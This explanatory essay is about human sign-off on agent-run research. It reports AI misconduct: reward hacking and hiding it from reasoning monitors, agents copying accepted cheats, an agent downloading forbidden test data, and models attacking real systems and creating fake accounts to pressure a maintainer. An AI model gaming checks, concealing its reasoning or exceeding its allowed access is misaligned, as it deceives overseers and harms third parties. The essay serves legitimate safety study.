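Suppose an agent reports that its method scored 90% on a test, and the claim is wrong. This could be an honest mistake, such as copying the number from the wrong row, as in the paper that gave a baseline's score of 0.9992 to the proposed method. It could be reward hacking, in which the agent tuned its method on the test questions because similar work earned high scores during its own training. Or it could be deliberate deception, in which the agent knows the claim is false and presents it so that the reviewer will believe it, in order to get something it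 wants.

A model can learn to reward hack without intending to deceive anyone. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader gives a low score to an attempt with a flaw it notices, but one with a flaw it misses scores as well as honest work, and often better, since taking a shortcut can be easier than solving the problem. After enough rounds, the model habitually produces flaws that the grader misses. Similarly, moths came to match the bark they rest on because birds ate the ones that stood out.

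Claims about how strong this pressure is in practice still rest largely on argument. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that researchers can test such claims quantitatively.

Reward hacking is hard to separate from deception, because models can reason about how their work will be checked. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has published excerpts from models' written reasoning. In one, a model given an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer, and whether they would catch what it is doing. In another, a model considers using code, which its instructions forbid, then reasons that someone will see it and decides to comply. Neither excerpt shows a long-term plan. For the person signing off,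 though, the model's motive matters less than whether the flaws in its work depend on what the check can catch.

### A worked example of selection

In an invented example, a reviewer catches 90% of plain flaws, 50% of subtle flaws and 5% of hidden flaws, and these flaws occur in the ratio 60:30:10.

| Flaw | Number | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
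| Subtle | 30 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Hidden | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100 | 69.5% | 69.5 | 30.5 |

The reviewer's overall sensitivity is about 70%. If selection removes the plain and subtle flaws and leaves only the hidden ones, sensitivity falls to 5%, even though the reviewer is as skilled and careful as before.

Selection would not have to run to completion to do damage. Suppose that each round of training keeps flaws in proportion to how often they escape the reviewer:

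new share of a flaw ∝ old share × (1 − catch rate)

After one round, the reviewer catches 44% of the flaws that occur, falling to 28% after two rounds and about 10% after five. Real training also rewards many other things, so these figures illustrate the direction of the change, not its speed. Even without any training, a second reviewer with the same habits would also catch 44% of the flaws the first reviewer missed.

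Removing the plain flaws is good in itself. If the 10 hidden flaws remain and nothing replaces the other 90, 9.5 flaws get through instead of 30.5. The signed work becomes worse only if training produces new hidden flaws. In this example, the total number of hidden flaws would have to exceed about 32 before more flaws got through than at the start.

The measured sensitivity is misleading in either case. Suppose a group plants ordinary errors in the mix above and its reviewer catches 70% of them. If 10% of the group's reports are flawed and the reviewer raises no false alarms, the group will expect 3.3% of signed reports to be flawed. If all the real flaws are hidden ones, the true share is 9.5%.

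The group would have trouble noticing a shift from ordinary flaws to hidden ones. The reviewer's rejection rate would fall from about 7% to about 0.5%, but it would also fall that far if the agents had improved so much that fewer than 1% of their reports were flawed. To tell the two cases apart, the group would need a check that finds hidden flaws.

Errors can come to match a signer's blind spots even if the signer takes no part in training. Developers can use models as graders, and agents that learn to get errors past a model may also get them past a person who overlooks the same things. How far people and models share blind spots in research review is unknown.

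### Agents that found the test answers

Two cases in Queen and colleagues' work on DiscoveryAgent closely resemble the abstract example. The researchers asked several research systems to predict how mutations affect proteins and scored them on ProteinGym, a public benchmark of laboratory measurements. They withheld the test portion from the agents, but it was also available online.

A rival system called Kosmos retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores during its run, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison. Their own system, working without human direction, also broke the rules by downloading held-out test data they had told it to avoid. An audit agent found the system using stored predictions of unclear origin, traced them to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web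 addresses, isolated the system's files more strictly and reran the research from there. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

A signer with only a report would have had little chance of catching this, and a rerun would have reproduced the score. Detection depended on the complete trace, as it did in the trial with human reviewers. The case is mild in that the system left the download in its records, where an auditor could find it. Queen and colleagues do not establish why the system fetched the data, and an agent that collects everything relevant to its task could do so without intending to deceive anyone.

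### Training pressure on written reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have a second model read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported in 2025 that a monitor based on GPT-4o caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read this reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs. The reasoning is less useful to a monitor if training teaches agents to leave out the incriminating parts.

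Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. In its October 2026 safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, Google estimated the effect of training that acts directly on written reasoning by analysing an existing run. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

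Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. Anyone tracking only the words would have thought the model had improved greatly when it was probably getting worse. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

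This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. The model also still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading its reasoning still had some use. Under the worked example's invented catch rates, where a reviewer catches 90% of the hacks that a model mentions and 5% of those it doesn't, overall sensitivity falls from about 80% to 59% over the run.

The effect can go further under stronger pressure. Vaid describes earlier work in which researchers added a monitor's verdict to the training reward. The agents kept reward hacking and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

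### Approved cheats as examples for other agents

When a radiologist overlooks a software error, the error harms one patient, and the software behaves the same way on the next exam. But research agents that share their results can learn from one another, so an approval may affect work the signer has never seen.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. The only way to pass was a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

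When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or not. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

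Several of the results bear directly on sign-off:

- One added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Withdrawing an approval therefore undid only part of its effect.
- An AI reviewer let through just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always with a label that said "rejected".
- Warnings helped. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two.

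A research group could therefore remove rejected work from the files that agents read and, where the work has to stay, state why it was rejected. This matters for shared records such as the leaderboard in the reward-hacking study, where a resubmitted method reached the top three.

The reviewer recognised almost all of these cheats. The experiments show how reward hacking can spread, but not whether it becomes harder to detect as it spreads. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit did not always persist. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

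### Reasoning that persuaded the monitor

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

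Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, and they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so by this account the incidents were not deliberate deception.

The biased reasoning still misled both automated monitors and people. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The new monitors caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures,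 largely because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

To find out whether Mythos 5 was mistaken, Anthropic reran it from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. An agent that attacks a real system by mistake should stop once the mistake becomes clear. Stronger signs that the system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had known that its target was a real company and assumed the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A research signer could test a suspicious study the same way, by restoring the agent's saved state, correcting the supposed misunderstanding and seeing whether the agent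 still takes the shortcut.

A separate incident came closer to an attack on human sign-off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes. A maintainer who decides whether to accept a contribution does much the same job as a person who signs off on research.

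*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

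All of this happened in exercises where the models had instructions to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that studies crop diversity has less reason to pressure anyone, but its task still counts as finished when a reviewer approves the work.

### Auditing the study and auditing the agent

Researchers planted flaws in machine-learning research code and found that neither frontier models nor people assisted by a model could detect them reliably. This suggests that a signer who has to judge one study from its paper and code may miss such flaws too.

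Auditing the agents themselves has produced a more encouraging result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and prepared two benign versions. An automated auditor tested each model in many situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts in all. A human researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to judge them from the results. The researcher identified all five correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model.

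The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so a human was needed to catch the other two. The auditor had correctly described their sabotage in individual transcripts, but left it out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. A signer who relies on an audit agent's summary of a research trace could miss evidence in the same way, and can guard against this by reading the few items the agent rated most suspicious.

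The test was small, with only five models, and coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. More importantly, Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and some saboteurs stated their aims outright in their reasoning. The researchers say the audit still needs testing on models that conceal their behaviour or recognise when they are being examined.

The two findings are compatible, because someone auditing an agent can search thousands of situations for one clear example of sabotage, while someone auditing a study has a single piece of work in which a flaw may look like a reasonable choice. In hospitals, regulators and buyers similarly test imaging software before any radiologist reads an exam with it. A research group could also test its agents separately, so that sign-off on each report would not be the only check. But an agent can pass an audit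 for sabotage and still reward hack, because a search for hostile intent may miss habits that don't involve it.

### The case that most errors are ordinary

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think research signers face mostly ordinary mistakes. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced were real results reported in the wrong place, and Nguyen and Bagci found mostly overstated claims. Even in the reward-hacking study, where agents competed for a score, confirmed cases of cheating were rare.

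Even in Vaid's experiments, cheating was uncommon without encouragement. In teams of 256 agents that saw an empty record, 2 of 159 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as severe.

The trend also looks favourable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the sceptic is right, checking the paper against the code and the records is still the best use of a signer's time.

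Most of this evidence counts only errors that somebody found. Fewer discovered cheats could mean fewer cheats or better hidden ones, as in the worked example. Google's run shows that the two can move in opposite directions, at least on a small scale. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. Still, hidden flaws being consistent with the data is not evidence that they exist, and nobody has shown that they are common in agent-run research.

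### Evidence that would separate the two views

The direction of an agent's errors can suggest whether training has selected for them. A number copied from the wrong row should make the agent's method look worse about as often as it makes it look better. If 40 of 50 misplaced numbers made the method look better, chance would almost never produce that split. But this would not prove that training had selected for such errors. Human researchers look harder for a bug when a result disappoints them, so bugs that improve their results are more likely to remain, and agents may have picked up the same habit from human work.

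Researchers could get a clearer answer by giving many agents the same tasks, telling half of them that reviewers will compare the code with the paper, and telling the other half that reviewers will read only the paper. They would then examine all the work equally closely. A lower error rate alone would mean little, because an announced check might make agents more careful in general. If the flaws moved from the places reviewers had promised to check to the places they had not, that would show that the flaws depend on the review. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is a small hint of such dependence.

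As groups replace their agents, they can also compare how many flaws normal review finds with how many turn up in a thorough, independent check of some accepted reports, such as a random audit. The developer has to keep the results of that check out of training. If errors are ordinary, both counts should fall roughly together as agents improve. If selection is at work, normal review will find fewer and fewer flaws while the independent check continues to find them.

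The most direct test is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reviewer's verdict counts towards the reward, and compare the flaws in their work. Google's comparison run did something close to this for written reasoning. Nobody outside the large developers can easily run this test on research agents, because it requires control of the training and enough computing power to train the model twice.

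## Licences, malpractice law and insurance behind the signature

Better tests of agents' errors would not give a signer a reason to look for those errors. American radiologists have strong personal reasons to look for errors before signing. They trained for years to earn the right to sign, a state can take that right away, and a harmed patient can sue. A researcher who signs off on agent-run research usually risks a job and a reputation, but sometimes risks neither.

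### Training, certification and the licence

After medical school, a future radiologist completes a year of clinical training and four years of radiology residency, according to the American Board of Radiology's guide *Get Certified in Diagnostic Radiology (DR)*. The first board exam takes about five and a half hours a day for three days. Of the 1,598 residents who took it for the first time in 2026, 93% passed. A second exam tests whether candidates can interpret images, consider alternative diagnoses and manage patients. After 2027 it will be oral, and candidates will discuss cases with seven examiners, one at a time.

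Board certification is a private credential, but the legal permission to practise is a licence from a state medical board, which can suspend or revoke it. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) sets out how the boards should treat AI. It notes that the boards regulate physicians, not tools, and holds the physician responsible for any harm from using AI. It says physicians should be able to explain why they followed the software and should record their reason when they depart from it. Following the software without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be".

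A board can therefore discipline a physician for a careless signature that harmed nobody. Inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. But the Federation of State Medical Boards' policy is only guidance, and the federation has formed a workgroup to draft fuller recommendations on AI.

A research signature has no similar backing. A doctorate shows that someone once did research, but no exam tests whether they can find a flaw in an agent's logs. The employer chooses who signs, and no public body can stop that person from signing.

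### What a patient has to prove

Malpractice is a matter of state law in the United States. According to *COVID-19 Vaccination and Medical Liability*, a survey of 18 countries, a patient must prove that the physician owed them a duty, that the physician's work fell below the standard of care, that this breach caused an injury, and that the law can compensate them for the damage. The patient must show that each is more likely true than not.

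A woman whose cancer appears a year after her mammogram was read as clear can easily establish duty, because the radiologist agreed to read her exam. Breach is harder to prove, because most of the earlier mammograms in the Swiss review looked normal even in hindsight, and a radiologist who misses what nobody could have seen has not breached that duty. Even if the tumour was visible, she must also show that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better outcome.

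The standard of care is what a reasonably competent professional would have done. American courts have traditionally judged this by custom, asking whether the physician departed from established practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a different test. According to an abstract reproduced in ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), reasonable care under the new test means the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent, and a jury can sometimes decide that the customary practice itself was not good enough. States can choose whether to adopt the new test, and many courts still rely heavily on custom.

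*Malpractice in Radiology* cites a nationwide American study, now more than ten years old, that found 14.83 claims of diagnostic error for every 1,000 years of radiology practice. Of these, 4.13 involved the breast, more than any other part of the body. If claims fell on radiologists at random, a radiologist who practised for 30 years would have about a 36% chance of facing at least one. *Radiologist burnout* reports that in one survey, more than 52% of breast imagers named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

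### What insurers will cover

Malpractice insurance pays for a radiologist's defence and for damages, which makes a lawsuit less of a threat. In return, the insurer can set conditions on how the radiologist works. Mousa writes that diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Insurers also worry that faulty software could harm many patients at once. Mousa says standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, with "no indemnity" for diagnoses that software makes on its own.

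Mousa does not name a policy with this wording, but Medical Protection, a UK-based organisation that defends and indemnifies doctors, has published a clear example. Its *New position* (2025) offers help with claims involving AI only if a human remains the decision-maker. It excludes "fully autonomous" systems, defined as those where no clinician maintains oversight or has the final say, and claims that arise from defects or technical limitations in the software. A doctor who signed a wrong reading could therefore end up arguing over whether they or the software were at fault.

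American insurers differ in how they treat AI-related claims. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for the industry, introduced an optional exclusion this year for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The exclusion is for general liability policies, which are separate from malpractice cover. The insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion. But an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI had played a part in a claim. Some insurers sell extra AI cover, and the maker of an autonomous product may itself indemnify the clinic.

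The evidence does not show that American malpractice insurers as a group refuse to cover unsigned readings. Where a policy requires a human decision-maker, the requirement does more to ensure that someone signs than that they check carefully, because a radiologist who approves everything at a glance still makes the final decision. An exclusion for generative AI could also affect a research organisation whether or not anyone signs, because the wording Jones Day quotes depends on where the loss came from and does not mention human review.

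### How jurors judge a radiologist who used AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used hypothetical cases to study how jurors might react to AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, and the researchers varied what the participants learned about AI. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

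| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's defence suffered much more when the AI system had found the bleed than it gained when the system had missed it. Lead author Michael Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, which would explain why they were more lenient when told its error rate.

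The team's next study varied how the radiologist used the software. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, adds that the patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it, 53% thought so. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage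 points.

These participants each judged a short written case alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages are a poor guide to verdicts. An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults concerned treatment decisions, not the reading of images. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports the experiment's conclusion that doctors who accept AI advice to give nonstandard treatment probably run less legal risk than many people think.

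Together the experiments suggest that radiologists may be legally safer agreeing with the software. A radiologist who overrules an AI flag and turns out to be wrong gives the patient's lawyer evidence. "This will be used against you", says Grayson Baird, an author of both brain-bleed studies, who expects patients to face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. A signer adds most to a machine's work by disagreeing with it when it is wrong, but the risk of a lawsuit makes one kind of disagreement, dismissing a false alarm, more dangerous for the signer.

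A research signer who works with an audit agent could face the same pressure. If the signer overrules a problem the agent flagged and the study later fails, the log will show who ignored the warning. Writing down a conclusion before seeing the agent's list already makes sense as a guard against automation bias. It would also protect the signer in this situation, though it requires a second look each time.

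### The same claim against a research signer

Suppose a researcher signs off on the reward-hacking study's training method, which lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 points. The developer uses the method in its next model. A year later, an engineering firm relies on a wrong calculation by that model, a walkway collapses, and a pedestrian breaks a leg.

The signer's clearest duty is to the developer, as its employee. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that American courts now tend to recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. That might include the pedestrian, whom the signer has never heard of, although some courts could decide that a developer owes nothing to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen. Employers share liability for their employees' negligence,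 so the pedestrian's lawyer would probably pursue the developer, which has more money, and the signer might never appear in court.

Breach depends on what a competent signer would have done. Radiology has textbooks, training programmes and thousands of potential expert witnesses to establish that. Review of agent-run research has no settled custom, and since peer reviewers miss most planted errors, missing a flaw is weak evidence of carelessness. The signer would be more likely to be found careless for missing something easy to see, such as the 10-point drop, which was in the scores. If the developer's written procedure also required signers to read the full results and this one read only the word "pass", a jury would have a definite standard to apply.

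Then the pedestrian has to prove causation. The injury must be one that would not have happened but for the signer's carelessness. If a careful reviewer would have caught a flaw of this kind only 30% of the time, the method would probably have gone ahead anyway, and the claim fails even if the signer admits to reading nothing. A better reviewer may not be enough either. Suppose careful review would have stopped the method with probability 0.7, and that without the method the model would have got the calculation right with probability 0.6. Taken together, the chance that careful review would have prevented the accident is:

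0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Each step is more likely than not, but the probability that all of them hold is no more than 50%. Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival in cases like this, but that rule applies mainly in medicine.

Between the approval and the accident, the developer also chose the training data, ran the safety tests and released the model, and the engineering firm chose to trust the model's answer. A court may decide that these decisions make the approval too remote a cause. Choi thinks the developer would have much less success blaming the model itself, because a company that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

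The broken leg is a physical injury, but most faulty research would do other kinds of damage, such as wasted computing time, a product that works less well than advertised or a rival study abandoned for no good reason. Choi explains that courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which they prefer to leave to contracts, but make an exception for professional malpractice. Whether many of these losses are recoverable could therefore depend on whether the law treats a research signer as a professional.

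### How one wrong result spreads

A misread scan usually harms one patient, but research results are meant to be reused, so an error in one result can spread to all the later work that relies on it.

If k later studies rely on a result and a share q of them carry its error forward, each wrong result produces R = kq more. After n rounds, the number of affected studies is:

R + R² + … + Rⁿ

If four studies rely on each result and half of them inherit its error, R is 2 and 14 later studies are affected after three rounds. If the later researchers check what they borrow and only a fifth of the studies inherit the error, R is 0.8 and the total never exceeds four. These numbers are invented, but they show why checking a result when it is reused can matter as much as the original signature. The gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma lasted so long partly because the researchers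 who used the lemma did not find it.

Spread of this kind has led to deaths in medicine. The DECREASE trials in the Netherlands supported giving patients beta-blockers before surgery, and treatment guidelines drew on them. In 2011 Erasmus Medical Center dismissed the lead investigator over breaches of research integrity. *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade* (Bouri, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2014) left out the discredited trials and found that starting the drugs before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%. Surgeons who had followed the guidelines were doing what their profession recommended.

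In AI development, one approval can affect even more people. A faulty training method affects every copy of the model it helps to train, and the fault can pass to the model's successor if the model writes training data or runs experiments for it. As in Vaid's experiments, withdrawing the approval would undo only part of the effect.

Spreading the harm across many people also weakens any legal claim. A patient with a missed cancer has suffered one large injury and knows who signed the report, whereas a million users who each get slightly worse answers have little reason to sue and may never learn that a particular study was the cause.

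### Sanctions that researchers already face

Scientific publishing does attach a named author to each piece of work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility, and holds human authors responsible for whatever the tools contributed. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, applies the same rule and can suspend people who break its policies. Before its 2026 meeting, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, warned authors that they were responsible for anything a language model had written and that it could reject a paper without review if they hid such use. The Agents4Science conference deliberately allowed AI authors.

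Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that agents undermine the assumption behind these rules. Every publication system relies on authors to check their work before reviewers do. They argue that when agents produce more than their owner can read, the author's check never happens, and no amount of review can replace it. The rules still allow an author to be punished afterwards, but they don't make the author able to check the work.

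Misconduct proceedings carry heavier penalties, including loss of federal funding. The US Public Health Service, which pays for much of the country's medical research, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The definition excludes honest error, but misconduct can be reckless as well as deliberate, and the revised rules describe recklessness as indifference to a known risk. That could cover a researcher who signs an agent's papers unread, knowing that the agent often reports experiments it did not run. It is not yet clear whether investigators will apply the rule this way. A signer who checked honestly and missed something has not committed misconduct, but a radiologist who did the same could still be liable for malpractice, which requires only carelessness.

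Much of the research that matters most to AI developers never leaves the company.

| Consequence for the signer | Who imposes it | Does it reach unpublished company research? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or retraction | Journals | No |
| Rejection or suspension | Conferences and preprint servers | No |
| Finding of misconduct | Universities and funding agencies | Only if the funding or a contract brings it under the rules |
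| Discipline or dismissal | Employer | Yes |
| Loss of reputation | Colleagues | Only among people who know about the work |

For unpublished work, the signer answers mainly to an employer that may want the result approved quickly. A research manager with a training run waiting gains from a fast approval, whereas a state medical board gains nothing when a radiologist signs more reports. The manager may also decide whether a later failure was the signer's fault.

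### Duties that fall on the company

Governments have so far placed duties on AI developers as organisations. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

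State law adds some penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, including for unpublished work. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

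The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A flawed internal study may therefore come under the Act only if it affects a model the company later releases.

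These rules reach private research better than journals can, and the company can pay a fine that no employee could. But they target severe risks and the company's overall procedures, and none requires a named person to answer for each study. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A misleading result about mathematics ability would rarely qualify. An outside auditor could still make individual signatures more meaningful by checking whether signers had the files and enough time to read them, and whether anyone had ever refused to sign.

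### Proposals for an AI profession

Choi has worked out in the most detail what malpractice law for AI would look like. In earlier work on software, Choi proposed three conditions for treating an occupation as a profession in law. The work must depend on subjective judgement because the field is an inexact art, those judgements must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society must need the service. The law holds members of such a profession to the customary standard, which allows any established school of practice above a minimum of competence.

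*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) applies these conditions to people who build AI models and finds a weaker case for holding them to a professional standard than there is for ordinary software developers. Much of their discretion comes early, when they choose the learning algorithm, its settings and the data, and they often reuse others' choices. Deep learning also relies on similar methods everywhere, so experts may come to agree on how to do it properly. AI is also not yet an essential service. Choi therefore favours strict liability in the near term, which makes the responsible party pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Later, courts could use the professional standard for matters of judgement and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also favours strict liability in the near term.

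A reviewer of agent-run research fits the first condition better than the model builders Choi was writing about, because most of the reviewer's work is judgement, such as deciding whether a benchmark supports a claim. The risk varies widely from study to study, and the public does not yet depend on these reviewers as it depends on doctors.

Sharma (2025) argues that a new standard of care in court is unlikely to improve how developers work unless AI engineering becomes a true profession, with self-governing institutions and a professional culture. Sharma criticises Choi for not going that far. Radiology gives some support to Sharma's view, because exams and licensing influence radiologists long before any patient sues.

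A common objection is that nobody can enforce a standard of care that does not exist. Software developers have argued for decades over what counts as reasonable practice, and agents change faster than software methods ever did. Choi replies that the customary standard suits divided fields, which is why the law adopted it for doctors and lawyers. Experts would have to testify about the customs, and some conduct is unacceptable to every school of thought. Approving a study whose results file is missing would be an obvious candidate. The reply is weaker where the whole field is careless, because a signer who skips the research trace would be safe under a customary standard if everyone else skipped it too. The American Law Institute's new test tries to close this gap for doctors.

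Liability could also make signers defensive. Researchers who might have to pay for a bad approval could demand endless reruns, refuse anything unusual or decline to sign at all, leaving useful safety research unused. More specifically, the mock-juror studies suggest that signers will give in to every flag an audit agent raises. Good procedure could remove some of this pressure. Jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had first read the scan independently, and when the jurors knew how often the software was wrong. A research group could likewise record each signer's independent first review and the audit agent's error rate, and could judge signers by whether they followed a sound procedure, without treating every failed result as an offence.

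The strongest objection is that a signer may take the blame for a system they had no control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complains that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that when a skilled professional stands between a product and the person it harms, courts may treat the professional's judgement as breaking the chain of causation back to the manufacturer. A company that sells research agents would then have a reason to want its customers to sign off on the agents' work, even if they could check very little of it.

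Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for a bad outcome when software is involved. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear that responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing on behalf of radiology societies on three continents, accept in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that liability may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician.

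Shared liability answers part of the objection, and within one company the employer's responsibility for its staff already has much the same effect. Whether the rest of the objection holds depends on what the signer has the power to do. A radiologist can order another image, overrule the software and refuse to issue a report, and a hospital that punished any of these would have trouble defending itself in court. A research signer who lacks the trace, enough time or the authority to stop a training run has much less control, and the blame for a bad approval belongs mostly with whoever designed the job.

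## When work can be released without a signature

If signers have too little time or power to catch errors, a research group could stop asking for signatures on some work and control errors in other ways. Medicine already allows this for a few kinds of image. Since 2018 American clinics have been able to use a product that screens for an eye disease without a physician reading the images. In September 2026 a German company announced European certification for software that can report some mammograms as normal by itself.

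### How the FDA separates assistive from autonomous software

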